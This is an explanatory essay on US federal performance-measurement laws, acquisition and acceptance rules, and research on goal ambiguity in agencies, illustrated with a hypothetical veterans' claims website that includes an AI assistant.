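# What decades of government performance measurement teach about writing requirements for AI systems

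## Performance laws, performance measures and how government buys AI

Performance measurement in government is the practice of stating what an agency should achieve, choosing quantities that show its progress, and publishing the results. US law has required federal agencies to do this since 1993. It is needed because legislators tend to state agencies' duties, or mandates, in general terms. *Government Performance Management* (2026), by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes one example. The 21st Century Integrated Digital Experience Act requires federal websites to be encrypted, searchable, mobile friendly and, among other things, "designed around user needs". Encryption is easy to check, but to check whether a website is designed around user needs, somebody must first decide who the users are, what they need and what evidence would settle the question.

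Suppose an agency pays disability benefits to veterans and lets them claim through a website. One official must report each year on how well the site serves veterans. Another must buy the software behind it, which may now include an AI assistant that helps people fill in the claim form. The first official needs a number that a congressional committee would accept as evidence, and the second needs a written requirement that a vendor can build to and the agency can test. Both must decide what serving veterans well means. It could mean a short form, which suits most veterans, or a longer one that picks up unusual injuries. If the officials don't decide, someone else will, perhaps the web team or the vendor's engineers.

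Researchers call this room for interpretation "goal ambiguity." The performance laws are a long-running attempt to reduce it within agencies, and the purchasing rules are meant to do the same in contracts.

### What each performance law added

Presidents tried to introduce performance measurement by directive before Congress required it by law. In the 1960s they borrowed a planning and budgeting system from the Defense Department, according to *Government Performance and Results Act*, a reference page by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work. Management by Objective replaced that system in the 1970s, followed by Zero-Base Budgeting. Little of this became established outside Defense. Senator William Roth introduced the first version of the Government Performance and Results Act (GPRA) in October 1990. Congress passed the act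 without objection, and it became law on August 3, 1993.

Under GPRA, an agency writes a strategic plan that states why it exists and what it intends to accomplish over several years. It also writes an annual performance plan that turns those aims into goals for a single year, names the indicators that will show progress, and explains how it will verify the data. In a yearly report, it compares its results with the goals. If it missed a goal, it must explain why and either give a schedule for reaching the goal or declare the goal impractical and say that the agency will change or drop it.

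Congress allowed for goals that are hard to quantify. An agency may put a goal into words if the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets and management, agrees that the agency cannot quantify it. The agency may then describe both a minimally effective program and a successful one, or describe the goal with "sufficient precision" for an independent assessment. An outsider must still be able to tell success from failure.

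GPRA left agencies to set their own goals and report on them. In the 2000s OMB began grading individual programs with the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART), which was a questionnaire OMB wrote, not a statute. Many of the questions had yes-or-no answers, and OMB set conditions for a yes. Under OMB's (2008) guidance to its reviewers, a program could earn a yes on one question only if it listed an efficiency measure with a baseline and targets. If a question had several parts, the program had to satisfy all of them to earn a yes.

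The GPRA Modernization Act of 2010, which President Obama signed in January 2011, set shorter deadlines and made named officials responsible for goals. The 24 agencies required by law to have a chief financial officer must each pick a few agency priority goals to reach within about two years and put a "goal leader" in charge of each goal. The agency's head and deputy head must review progress every quarter. For problems that no single agency owns, OMB sets four-year cross-agency priority goals. It publishes all of this on one website, Performance.gov. The Act also set consequences that increased with each consecutive year of missed goals. After one year, the agency had to send OMB an improvement plan. After two, the administration had to send Congress a remedy. After three, OMB had to recommend corrective action, which could include a smaller budget or a change to the agency's statute.

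A measure can show that claims arrive faster without showing why. The Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018 (the Evidence Act), which became law in January 2019, addresses that gap by creating the posts of evaluation officer, chief data officer and statistical official. The evaluation officer oversees a "learning agenda", a list of questions the agency needs to answer. OMB's *Performance Measurement and Evaluation* distinguishes performance measurement, the ongoing collection of data on measures chosen in advance, from evaluation, a single systematic study of how well a program, or part of one, works. In Circular A-11, its standing instructions to agencies, OMB (2025) allows causal conclusions only from impact evaluations, which compare people whom a program reached with people whom it did not reach or reached differently.

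The *Federal Agency Performance Act of 2024*, approved on December 23, 2024, wrote into law a review that OMB had directed agencies to conduct since 2012. At least once a year, an agency's head and its chief operating officer must review every goal in the strategic plan. They must judge how likely the agency is to reach each goal and whether its programs, regulations and other activities contribute as planned. Cross-agency goals must now fit within one presidential term and have at least two leaders, one from the Executive Office of the President and one from an agency that contributes to the goal. The act also removed the four subsections of the earlier law that set escalating consequences for missed goals, so the system now relies on review and publicity.

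### The vocabulary of measurement

The claims website can carry all the terms that officials use in these plans. The numbers here are invented.

| Term | Meaning | On the claims website |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Money, time and other resources that the work consumes | Developers' hours and the price of the software |
| Output | What the agency or system produces | Claims that veterans file through the site |
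| Outcome | The change in the world that the output should bring about | Veterans who qualify receive the right payment |
| Measure | A quantity that shows how well something goes | The share of people who start the form and submit it |
| Target | A level of the measure to reach by a date | From 60 percent to 80 percent by September 30, 2027 |
| Proxy | A measure that stands in for something nobody can measure directly | The same share, standing in for "user needs" |

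OMB uses "indicator" for what most people call a "measure", and treats the words as equivalent. It defines a performance goal as an indicator with a target and a time period. "Improve the claim form" is therefore not a performance goal, and neither is "80 percent completion" without a date. OMB also asks agencies to give the baseline where they have one, since a site at 60 percent would have to improve a lot to reach a target of 80 percent, while a site at 82 percent has already met it.

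Most of the difficulty lies in the distinction between outputs and outcomes. OMB strongly encourages agencies to set goals for outcomes, such as a lower rate of new infections for a program against HIV. But it accepts that a program's effect on the final outcome may be too small, or too hard to separate from other causes, to measure. An agency may then use an intermediate outcome, such as the share of schools that adopt an effective literacy program. It may also use an output if there is "a reasonable connection, and preferably a strong positive correlation" between the output and the outcome. The agency should have evidence for that connection or, if it has none, a clear argument.

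That amounts to a rule for proxies, and the form's completion rate shows why one is needed. A veteran who submits the form has probably found it usable, but the rate would also rise if the agency deleted the hardest questions, including the one that would have revealed a particular injury. Under OMB's circular, agencies can watch for unwanted side effects like this with a contextual indicator, a second measure that has no target. Here it might be the share of claims that staff send back for missing information.

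How good the data must be depends on what people will do with it. The 2010 Act requires agencies to state the level of accuracy their data needs for the "intended use", and OMB concludes from this that high-stakes decisions should rest on several kinds of evidence. A completion rate from a rough sample may be enough to decide which page to redesign next, but it is weak evidence for paying a vendor a bonus.

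### The stages and documents of a federal purchase

Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal purchases, an acquisition begins when an agency establishes what it needs. Staff who know the work write requirements for what the purchased system must do or achieve. A contracting officer, who has the authority to commit the government, puts the requirements into a solicitation, and vendors respond with offers. The officer then awards a contract to one of them. The vendor delivers, the agency inspects, and an authorized official accepts or rejects the result. The agency continues monitoring until the contract ends. An AI system goes through the same stages as any other purchase, with additional guidance from OMB.

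Executive Order 14275 set off a rewrite of the whole FAR, and for now there are two versions to read. George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026) explains that agencies already apply the new wording through "class deviations", blanket permissions to depart from the official text, while formal rulemaking continues. In June 2026 OMB (2026) announced the first of three releases of proposed rules. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), a federal office that represents small businesses, invited comments by July 23 on parts including Part 37, which governs contracts for services.

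"Statement of work" is the general term for the part of a contract that describes what the vendor must do. An agency can use it to prescribe the method, down to the number of developers and the hours they work. In performance-based acquisition, the agency instead states the results it wants and how it will check them, and leaves the method to the vendor. The term "performance-based acquisition" dates from a 2006 rule, *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Change to Performance-based Acquisition*, by DoD, GSA and NASA, the three agencies that issue the FAR. Before that, officials called it performance-based contracting.

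The central document of such a purchase is the performance work statement, which sets out the required results and the standards for judging them. The agency can write it. Alternatively the agency can publish a shorter statement of objectives and let each vendor propose a work statement in reply. The older text of *Part 37* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation gives the minimum contents of a statement of objectives:

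- purpose
- scope or mission
- period and place of performance
- background
- performance objectives, meaning the required results
- any operating constraints

The statement of objectives does not become part of the contract. Suppose the agency writes "serve the needs of veterans" in its objectives, and the winning vendor's work statement promises that the site will be available 99 percent of the time. The agency can enforce the availability promise, but it cannot enforce the objective unless the work statement includes that too. The FAR guards against this by requiring the agency to evaluate any standards a vendor proposes and decide whether they meet its needs.

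The two versions of Part 37 differ on when a contract must include measurable standards. The older text requires them in every performance-based contract, but requires agencies to describe results rather than methods only "to the maximum extent practicable". The *FAR Overhaul* version requires the work statement to describe the outcome, without exception, but requires "meaningful and measurable performance standards" only as far as practicable. An agency could therefore comply with a work statement that names an outcome and attaches no number to it, provided it judged numbers impracticable. It could easily reach that judgment for a vague goal like "designed around user needs".

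A quality assurance surveillance plan sets out how the agency will check the vendor's work. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 46.4* (2026), the plan should specify all the work that needs surveillance and the method of surveillance, and the agency should prepare it together with the statement of work. Preparing the two together helps the agency catch unfinished requirements before any vendor has bid. For example, an official who requires a website to serve its users will find that the requirement is unfinished when she has to write down how she would observe that.

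Acceptance is the formal step at which the government takes ownership of a product or approves a service as performance of the contract. An acceptance test is the test a system must pass before that step. The *FAR Overhaul* version of Part 46, which covers quality, divides defects into three grades. A minor defect hardly affects use, a major one is likely to make the product fail or become much less usable, and a critical one is likely to endanger people or stop a vital mission. Under Subpart 46.4, the contracting officer should reject work that does not conform to the contract, but must ordinarily let the vendor fix it first if there is time. An officer who accepts a product with major or critical defects must get a lower price or something else in return. If the officer rejects work too late, the law may treat it as accepted. The officer makes all these decisions by comparing the work with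 the contract's requirements, so a vague requirement gives the officer weak grounds for refusing anything.

The rules are looser for commercial products, roughly those that vendors also sell to the public. Under the overhauled Part 46, the government must rely on the vendor's own quality system instead of government inspection and testing until the vendor offers the product for acceptance, unless inspection during production is customary in that market. The agency may still inspect the product at that point. An AI model that a company sells by subscription to thousands of customers would probably fall under this rule. But it also resembles what the same part describes as a complex item, which has quality characteristics "not wholly visible in the end item". For such items, the buyer has to establish conformance step by step through measurements and tests.

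### Audits and their criteria

Acceptance is the buyer's own check. In an audit, someone other than the people who run a system or program examines it against stated criteria. For federal agencies, the auditor is usually GAO or the agency's inspector general. Audits also differ from the evaluations that the Evidence Act calls for, and OMB keeps the two apart by barring an agency's evaluation officer from serving in the inspector general's office.

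Criteria are statements of what should be the case. Without them, an auditor can describe a website but has no basis for finding fault with it. GAO had unusually clear criteria when it audited the performance system in 2025 and 2026. Its auditors took 15 requirements for strategic reviews from the 2024 Act and checked OMB's guidance and four agencies' documents against each one. They marked a requirement as addressed if the documents covered all its elements, partially addressed if they covered some, and not addressed if they covered none. Government auditing standards also required them to gather enough suitable evidence to give their findings a reasonable basis. A second team using the same documents would probably have given much the same ratings.

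The criteria also limit what an audit can find. GAO's scale measured whether documents covered the law's requirements, so an agency could have scored full marks even if its reviews changed nothing. An auditor examining the veterans' AI assistant would look for criteria in the statute, OMB's policies and the contract. If the only criterion in all three was "designed around user needs", the auditor would have to invent a standard, and the agency could fairly object that it had never agreed to it.

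## What goal ambiguity is and how researchers measure it

For decades, scholars of public administration asserted that government agencies have vaguer goals than businesses, but in repeated surveys, managers in government and business rated their organizations' goals about equally clear and measurable. *Goals, Ambiguity, and Performance in U.S. Federal Programs and Agencies* (Jung, 2009) discusses two possible reasons: scholars had not defined goal ambiguity carefully, and they had relied on managers' opinions to measure it. An official who has worked at an agency for years may feel sure what its goal means, while a colleague feels just as sure that it means something else.

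Chun and Rainey (2005), in *Goal ambiguity in US Federal Agencies*, tried to fix both problems. They defined goal ambiguity as the extent to which a goal or set of goals "allows leeway for interpretation", and they looked for that leeway in documents about 115 federal agencies instead of asking managers. On this definition, an agency can have an ambiguous goal even if everyone who works there feels certain what it means.

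### How ambiguity differs from conflict, difficulty and discretion

Two goals conflict when reaching one makes it harder to reach the other. An office might have to decide every veteran's claim within 100 days and get 98 percent of its decisions right. Both goals are clear, but careful checking takes time, so in a busy month the office may have to miss one of them. A harder case is Chun and Rainey's example of a law that tells an agency both to develop natural resources and to conserve them. These duties also conflict, but they are loose enough that an official can make the conflict seem to disappear by choosing a convenient reading of "conserve". Legislators may prefer such loose wording. Jung describes a 1984 study by Regan of personal information policies in the United States and Britain, which found that clearer goals threatened more organizations' turf and led to more conflict among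 them.

Difficulty is how high a goal sits on a scale of performance. A goal can be difficult or ambiguous without being both. Putting men on the moon was extremely difficult, but anyone could tell whether it had happened. Difficulty and ambiguity are harder to separate when nobody knows how to solve the problem. "Halve overdose deaths by 2030" is a clear goal even if no one has a method for reaching it. But difficulty can lead people to write ambiguous goals, because an agency that doubts it can succeed has a good reason to promise to "address overdose deaths" instead.

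Discretion that Congress grants on purpose is the hardest of the three to separate from ambiguity. If an agency has discretion only over methods, its goal can still be exact, like the required result in a performance work statement. But some regulators have mandates to regulate business "in the public interest, convenience, or necessity", which also gives them discretion over what the goal means. Such a goal is ambiguous by definition, whether Congress chose the phrase because it trusted the regulator's expertise or because it couldn't agree on anything more precise. Calling a goal ambiguous is therefore not necessarily a criticism, and Rainey and Jung, in *A conceptual framework for analysis of goal ambiguity*, review authors who see good effects as well as bad ones.

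### Four dimensions of ambiguity in agencies

A goal may be clear enough for one purpose and too vague for another, so Chun and Rainey measured four dimensions of goal ambiguity separately. Lee (2006), who extended their dataset in *The Political Environment of Public Organizations*, explains how they computed three of the dimensions. Jung describes the remaining one, mission comprehension ambiguity.

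**Mission comprehension ambiguity** is the leeway a mission allows in "comprehending, explaining, and communicating" it. To measure it, Chun and Rainey ran each agency's mission through the Gunning Fog Index, a readability formula that *Mission Statements in Universities* (2021) also applies to universities:

Fog index = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

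The result is roughly the number of years of schooling a reader needs. A mission scores high if it has long sentences and long words. The Plain Writing Act, the law that tells agencies to write clearly, states its purpose in a 30-word sentence, and seven of those words have at least three syllables. That gives a score of about 21, or several years of graduate school. Quartz's *The US government's websites are so unreadable* notes that the sentence also seems to fail the Web Clarity Index, another readability test.

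**Directive goal ambiguity** is the leeway in turning a mission or general goal into guidelines for specific actions. Since a vague law forces an agency to write rules before anyone can carry it out, Chun and Rainey divided the pages of rules each agency had issued by the pages of statute it administered. They took both counts from the federal codes published in 2000. The average agency had about five pages of rules for each page of law. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had 62, and the next highest agency had 16. Lee left OSHA out of the analysis of directive ambiguity because it influenced the results so strongly.

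The political scientist Kenneth Meier introduced this ratio in 1980 to measure agencies' power, reasoning that officials who write more rules make more policy. It is an awkward measure of ambiguity, because a high ratio could mean either that Congress was unclear or that it deliberately left the decision to the agency. The rules may also have already removed the ambiguity. With 62 pages of OSHA rules for every page of law, an employer may know exactly how high a guardrail must be. A low ratio is no easier to interpret, because officials may prefer to leave a vague statute alone and keep the power that uncertainty gives them. Chun and Rainey suggested this when they found lower ratios at agencies with more interest groups. The ratio is probably a better measure of how much a statute left to the agency than of how much ambiguity the agency's staff still face.

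**Evaluative goal ambiguity** is the leeway in judging an agency's progress toward its mission. To measure it, Chun and Rainey used the plans and reports that agencies published under GPRA between 1998 and mid-2000. Coders classified every performance indicator as subjective or objective, and as oriented toward workload or results. An agency's score is the percentage of its indicators that are subjective or workload-oriented. Scores averaged 55 percent and ranged from 6 to 94 percent. An agency near the top of that range might report how many inspections it carried out and describe its service as "improved", without showing whether anything became safer.

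This dimension has the best supporting evidence of the four. When a second person coded 20 of the agencies independently, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.91, and Lee got 0.97 with a third coder. Agencies with more ambiguous indicators also tended to get worse grades from GAO for the clarity of their performance plans, with a correlation of 0.52 across 24 agencies. But a workload indicator such as "decide 400,000 claims" can be perfectly precise about the number and still leave open to interpretation whether deciding that many claims counts as serving veterans well.

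**Priority goal ambiguity** is the leeway in deciding which of several goals comes first. Chun and Rainey measured it by counting each agency's long-term strategic goals and its annual performance targets. They converted each count to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average, and then averaged the two z-scores. An agency one standard deviation above average in strategic goals and two above in annual targets would score 1.5. The actual scores ran from −1.21 to 2.66, so an agency at the top had far more goals and targets than most.

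### What readability scores and goal counts miss

The fog index measures how hard a sentence is to read, which makes it a poor proxy for how many meanings a mission allows. "Keep people safe" scores 1.2, so a small child should understand it, but it doesn't specify which people, which dangers or how safe. "Adjudicate disability compensation applications within three months" scores about 26, although a claims officer would know what to do and could check whether it had been done.

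The statistical results are discouraging too. Chun and Rainey found factors that predicted the other three dimensions but none that predicted the fog score. Jung applied the index to the missions of individual programs, also found no predictor, and dropped it. This doesn't prove that the measure is bad, since the causes could be something nobody measured. More worryingly, agencies whose missions had higher fog scores got higher ratings from their employees for managerial effectiveness and customer service. In the same survey data, Chun and Rainey found that directive and evaluative ambiguity were associated with lower ratings.

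*Organizational goal ambiguity and job satisfaction* replaced the readability score with an item from an employee survey, and found that employees who had more trouble understanding the mission were less satisfied with their jobs. The survey at least draws on the people who have to understand the mission, but it brings back the original problem, because two employees can both say they understand a mission and interpret it differently. People who like their jobs may also be more willing to say they understand the mission. It would be more convincing to give several employees the same difficult case and compare what they say the mission requires.

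Counting goals has a similar weakness. A manager with 30 goals and a published ranking knows what to do first, while a manager with only two, to develop resources and to conserve them, may not. Yet the first manager's agency would score higher for priority ambiguity. The checks on this measure don't show whether it captures ambiguity, because they are partly counts themselves. Chun and Rainey found a correlation of 0.58 with the number of units that report directly to the agency's head, but an agency with many units may just do many things. Lee found that agencies with higher scores did worse on two PART questions, which asked among other things whether programs had "a limited number" of goals.

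Counting an agency's goals is still useful as a warning, because the more goals it has, the more often two of them will compete for the same staff and the more someone will need to rank them. To find out whether anyone has ranked them, a researcher would have to look for weights, tie-breaking rules or budget decisions that put one goal ahead of another.

### Three dimensions of ambiguity in programs

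An agency can run dozens of programs, and an average for the whole agency hides the differences among them. Jung moved the analysis down to 767 federal programs, using their 2007 entries in PART, which recorded every program's goals in the same format. The missions and statutes behind individual programs were hard to use, so the three new measures rely on the lists of performance objectives. Each is a percentage:

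- **Target-specification ambiguity** = objectives without a concrete target ÷ all objectives × 100
- **Time-specification ambiguity** = objectives listed as both annual and long-term, with no steps toward the final target ÷ all objectives × 100
- **Program evaluation ambiguity** = output and output-efficiency measures ÷ all measures × 100

The Delta Regional Authority had a target of 30 days for handling complete grant applications. A program that supports Howard University listed its number of full-time students as an objective but gave no target for it. The Border Patrol listed miles of border under control as a long-term objective and seizures at checkpoints as an annual one. It listed the number of border enforcement staff as both, without any steps from the annual objective to the long-term one. On the evaluation measure, a job training program scores worse if it counts the people who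 complete its course than if it counts those who find a job within a year. Efficiency measures compare outputs or outcomes with the money or time they take, and Jung treats only those that use outputs as ambiguous.

The claims website from the previous section could have five objectives, again with invented numbers:

| Objective | Target | Period | Type of measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that veterans file through the site | 400,000 | Annual | Output |
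| Calls that the help desk answers | None | Annual | Output |
| Cost per claim filed | $12 | Both, with no steps | Output efficiency |
| Qualified veterans who receive the right payment | 95 percent | Long-term | Outcome |
| Qualified veterans who never claim | "Fewer" | Long-term | Outcome |

Two of the five objectives lack a concrete target, since "fewer" doesn't give a number, so target-specification ambiguity is 40 percent. One objective is both annual and long-term, so time-specification ambiguity is 20 percent. Three measures concern outputs or output efficiency, so program evaluation ambiguity is 60 percent. If the agency deleted the last objective, its target-specification score would improve from 40 to 25 percent, but it would no longer track the veterans it fails to reach.

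These measures are easy to reproduce. When a second coder scored 30 programs, the results correlated with Jung's at 0.97 or higher on all three. It is less certain that they measure what they should. Jung checked them against outside data that covered whole agencies, so the checks compare about 25 agency averages instead of 767 programs. The most persuasive result is for time specification. In agencies where more objectives were both annual and long-term, employees agreed less with the statement "I know how my work relates to the agency's goals and priorities" (a correlation of −0.54).

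The three scores hardly correlate with one another, with the strongest correlation between any two at −0.15. A program can therefore have a number and a date for every objective and still measure only its own activity. The percentages also give trivial and vital objectives the same weight. They are unstable for programs with few objectives, since a program with only one can score only 0 or 100.

### What predicts ambiguity

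Lee used regression, which estimates how each factor relates to an outcome while holding the others constant, to find which kinds of agency have more ambiguous goals. The analysis left out mission comprehension, so this table shows how each factor relates to the other three dimensions of goal ambiguity. For these results, Lee combined attention from Congress, the president and the media into one score.

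| Agencies with... | Directive ambiguity | Evaluative ambiguity | Priority ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| More political and media attention | No clear link | Higher | Higher |
| A larger share of public funding | Higher | Higher | No clear link |
| More complex tasks | Higher | Higher | No clear link |
| More routine tasks | No clear link | Lower | No clear link |
| More interest groups at budget hearings | Lower | No clear link | Higher |
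| Greater age | Lower | Lower | No clear link |
| A mixed role instead of a regulatory one | Lower | Lower | No clear link |
| No regulatory role instead of a regulatory one | No clear link | No clear link | Higher |
| More management and program analysts | No clear link | Lower | No clear link |

Lee measured congressional attention by counting GAO reports about an agency and its mentions in the Congressional Record. For presidential attention, Lee counted the agency's political appointees and its mentions in presidential documents, and for media attention, articles in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. In an agency one standard deviation above average in overall attention, the share of indicators that were subjective or workload-oriented was about 6 percentage points higher than in an otherwise similar agency. Attention from each of the three sources also predicted both evaluative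 and priority ambiguity when Lee tested it alone. Priority ambiguity was more strongly linked to attention from Congress and the president than to media attention, which makes sense because Congress and the president can give an agency new duties.

Most of the attention data came from 1997 or earlier, before the agencies wrote the goals that Chun and Rainey coded. That makes it a little more plausible that attention leads to ambiguity. But agencies change slowly, and the regressions can't rule out that an agency with a sprawling mission had attracted attention for years because the mission gave people so much to argue about. Lee found that congressional attention was less strongly linked to priority ambiguity at agencies with governing boards, fixed terms for their leaders or rules on party balance. These arrangements are supposed to shield agencies from political pressure, so the finding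 supports the idea that pressure adds goals. The same arrangements made no clear difference to the link with presidential attention.

The result for public funding is fairly simple to explain, because an agency that earns money from customers can look at its sales, while one funded by appropriations has to construct another measure of success. Complexity makes goals more ambiguous because legislators who don't understand a technical problem write less specific laws, and officials who can't trace causes and effects find it hard to name an outcome. Lee used the share of professionals on an agency's staff as a proxy for complexity. A share ten percentage points higher was associated with nearly 2 points more evaluative ambiguity. Routine work, which Lee measured by the share of clerical and blue-collar staff, was associated with less evaluative ambiguity. For example, it is easier to write a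 good indicator for delivering mail than for regulating telecommunications.

The evidence on regulators only partly supports scholars' usual complaint that regulatory mandates are vague. Agencies that mixed regulation with other work scored about 19 points lower on evaluative ambiguity than purely regulatory agencies, but Lee found no clear difference between purely regulatory agencies and those with no regulatory role. If regulation itself caused the ambiguity, agencies with no regulatory role should have scored at least as low as the mixed ones. The way agencies were classified may partly explain this pattern. An agency in a directory of federal regulators counted as purely regulatory if it spent at least 10 percent of its budget on staff pay, and as mixed if it spent less. The mixed group therefore contains agencies with large budgets relative to their payrolls, and something else about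 such agencies may explain their clearer indicators.

Jung found that programs the government ran through grants, contracts and research funding had more missing targets and more confusion between annual and long-term goals than programs it ran directly. Jung argues that this is because such programs have to satisfy more outside groups. Programs with better PART scores for planning in 2006 had fewer missing targets in 2007, but this is nearly true by definition, since the planning questions included whether a program had ambitious targets.

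Lee's result for management and program analysts avoids that circularity because it uses personnel records. Each additional percentage point of staff in these jobs was associated with about 0.8 points less evaluative ambiguity, but with no clear change in the other two dimensions. This is roughly what one would expect, since an analyst can replace a count of inspections with a measure of injuries, but only Congress can rewrite a vague statute or take back a duty it has assigned.

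## Whether clearer goals make agencies perform better

The argument behind the performance laws assumes that officials can make a vague goal specific without changing it, that a specific goal directs people's effort because they know what to work on and can tell when they fall short, and that better-directed effort produces better results. If all three assumptions are true, filling in a missing target or replacing a count of inspections with a measure of injuries should improve an agency's results.

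Most of the research concerns effort and results. Little of it examines whether a goal keeps its meaning when officials make it specific, though the argument for clearer goals looks weakest there. For example, officials could turn "serve veterans well" into "raise the share of people who finish the form to 80 percent by September 30, 2027". Staff would know what to aim for, but a veteran could reasonably object that a higher completion rate isn't what Congress promised.

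### Goal-setting experiments

The claim about effort comes from goal-setting theory, which the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham developed. It predicts that people with a specific goal will do better than people told to do their best. Jung cites a 1986 review by Latham and Lee, which reached this conclusion from 14 laboratory experiments and 8 field studies. The psychologist Albert Bandura's explanation was that people with an explicit standard know what kind of effort they need and how much, and can see clearly when they have succeeded. Bandura also argued that near goals motivate people more than distant ones, although a distant goal can help if people can see the steps toward it.

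In an experiment, the researcher decides who gets which goal, so the people with specific goals aren't simply the more capable ones. No study of federal agencies has that advantage. But an experimenter can also pick a task where everyone agrees what counts as success. If volunteers are told to solve 20 sums instead of "as many as you can", nobody will question whether 20 sums is a fair reading of the goal. The volunteers also control the result, whereas a job training program depends on whether local employers are hiring. The experiments therefore support the claim about effort well, but they leave out much of what makes an agency's goals difficult.

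### Evidence from agencies and programs

In *Goal ambiguity and organizational performance in US Federal agencies*, Chun and Rainey (2005) compared the ambiguity scores they had computed from agencies' documents with a 2000 survey of federal employees. The survey was run by the National Partnership for Reinventing Government, the Clinton administration's management reform office. Employees' answers gave each agency a score for managerial effectiveness, customer service, productivity and work quality. After controlling for many other factors, Chun and Rainey found that agencies with more directive ambiguity (statutes that leave more to the agency's rules) and more evaluative ambiguity (indicators that are subjective or count workload) scored lower on all four. Agencies with more priority ambiguity, measured by counting goals, scored lower on managerial effectiveness.

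The main strength of this comparison is that its two halves come from different sources. But employees rated their own agencies, and people who are fed up with their managers may also underrate the quality of the work.

Jung compared ambiguity scores from the 767 programs' 2006 entries with the programs' 2007 ratings under PART, OMB's questionnaire. OMB scored each program from 0 to 100 in four sections and combined the section scores into a weighted overall score. The table shows how many standard deviations lower a rating was when ambiguity was one standard deviation higher.

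| Type of ambiguity | Design (20% of rating) | Planning (10%) | Management (20%) | Results (50%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing targets | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| No steps between annual and long-term goals | 0.09 | No clear link | 0.07 | No clear link | 0.08 |
| Outputs instead of outcomes | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The two smallest figures for management are significant only at the 10 percent level. Missing targets matter most in every column. If a program has a typical overall score of 69, Jung's estimates imply a score of about 62 for an otherwise similar program whose share of objectives without targets is one standard deviation (about 33 percentage points) higher, a noticeable but not dramatic difference.

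Jung then measured performance without relying on OMB's opinion. For every program objective with data, Jung divided the actual result by the target, then averaged these ratios for each of 97 agencies. For example, the Agricultural Marketing Service aimed for 90 percent accuracy in its grading and certification services and reached 88 percent, a ratio of 0.978. The average agency scored 0.967. An agency with one standard deviation more missing targets scored about 0.03 lower, and the same increase in either of the other two kinds of ambiguity went with a drop of about 0.02. Other factors mattered just as much. Agencies with more programs achieved less of their targets, and agencies outside the cabinet departments achieved more.

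### How far OMB's ratings built in the result

A skeptic would say that programs with measurable goals got better PART ratings because PART rewarded them for having such goals. The questionnaire asked whether a program's purpose was clear and whether it had specific annual measures. Even the results section, which made up half the rating, concerned results that a program could report accurately and consistently. A program without targets could hardly show that it had met them. OMB gave programs that lacked acceptable measures or data a separate rating, "Results Not Demonstrated". A low score could therefore mean either that a program had done badly or that nobody could tell how it had done.

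Jung replies that the ambiguity measures use different information from the questions, and that the scores overlap little. Missing targets correlate at only −0.12 with design scores, and confusion between annual and long-term goals at only −0.03 with planning scores. But the correlations to worry about are those of missing targets with planning scores (−0.32), since the planning questions asked about targets, and with results scores (−0.40).

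Jung also points out that a specific target makes failure easier to detect, so clear goals ought to expose weak programs as well as make strong ones look good. But OMB's rules required a program to meet conditions to earn a yes, so vague programs did not get the benefit of the doubt, which weakens this argument. Another of Jung's findings suggests that the ratings partly measured paperwork. Programs that OMB had assessed more recently scored higher on design, planning and management, but not clearly higher on results. Jung suggests that managers may have learned to prepare better reports.

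The 97-agency comparison avoids OMB's grading but has a similar weakness, because it measures performance as the ratio of results to targets, which cannot be calculated without a target. The ratio also rewards cautious targets. An agency that expects to reach 88 percent can set a target of 80 percent and score 1.1, and the top agency in the data scored 1.25. If some agencies are good at writing targets that are both precise and easy, they will appear to have clear goals and perform well.

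It helps to measure clarity with a source other than PART, OMB's questionnaire, even if PART still supplies the performance scores. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012) does this with a survey by the government's personnel office, which more than 200,000 federal employees completed in both 2006 and 2008. It measures clarity as the share of an agency's staff who strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals and priorities. The average was only 31 percent. Among 141 agencies, one standard deviation more clarity (7 percentage points) went with a PART results score about 4 points higher, compared with an average score of about 55.

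The 4 points shrank to less than a tenth of a point when Carrigan compared agencies within the same department and allowed for whether they combined regulation with other work. But the margin of error was about 6 points in either direction, and there were too few agencies per department to tell whether clarity helps.

Two other studies connect PART's ambiguity scores to a separate 2005 survey of federal employees. Jung and Rainey (2011), in *Organizational goal characteristics and public duty motivation in U.S. federal agencies*, found that employees of agencies with more ambiguous goals were less likely to say that their duty as public employees motivated them to do a good job. Jung (2014), in *Organizational goal ambiguity and job satisfaction in the public sector*, found lower job satisfaction where programs had vaguer targets, timelines and priorities. OMB's grading habits are unlikely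 to explain these results. The results fit the claim that clear goals affect effort, but motivated and satisfied employees may still fail to pay veterans the right amount.

### Which came first, clarity or performance

All these studies compare different agencies or programs with one another. None follows a set of agencies before and after they clarified their goals. Jung's data are a year apart, but the regressions don't control for each program's 2006 performance score, which Jung left out because many programs had the same score in both years. So even with the lag, we can't tell programs that improved after setting clear targets from programs that had been good all along.

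Performance could easily influence how clear an agency's goals are, since managers who doubt they can succeed have a reason to avoid numerical targets. Or a capable manager may produce both good targets and good results, in which case giving the same targets to a weaker manager would achieve little.

Easy programs may also be easier to specify. An office that mails checks can name a target and hit it, but one that funds basic research may struggle to do either. The panel paper *The Effects of Program Type and Goal Ambiguity On Performance* assumes that some types of program face more ambiguity than others. Jung's regressions partly account for such differences by comparing programs within the same agency and controlling for size, budget growth and whether the government runs the program itself or pays others to run it. But they don't control for difficulty, which can vary greatly between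 programs in one agency. Jung accepts that some programs should not specify their goals prematurely and that clarifying goals does not solve every problem.

In the remaining evidence, clearer goals are fairly consistently linked to better performance. The links are small to moderate, and experiments make a causal explanation plausible. Clear goals very likely have some effect on agencies, but it is probably smaller than the program ratings suggest.

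### The case for keeping some ambiguity

Even if clarity does help agencies perform, it may have drawbacks that the ratings don't measure. The first is that it can make it harder for legislators to agree. Suppose half of a committee wants a short claim form so that more veterans apply, and the other half wants a long one so that staff catch more errors. Both halves can vote for a form "designed around user needs". If someone insists on a numerical target, there may be no law, and veterans may be worse off than under a vague one. Lee found that agencies under more political attention have more ambiguous goals, as one would expect if vagueness often holds a coalition together.

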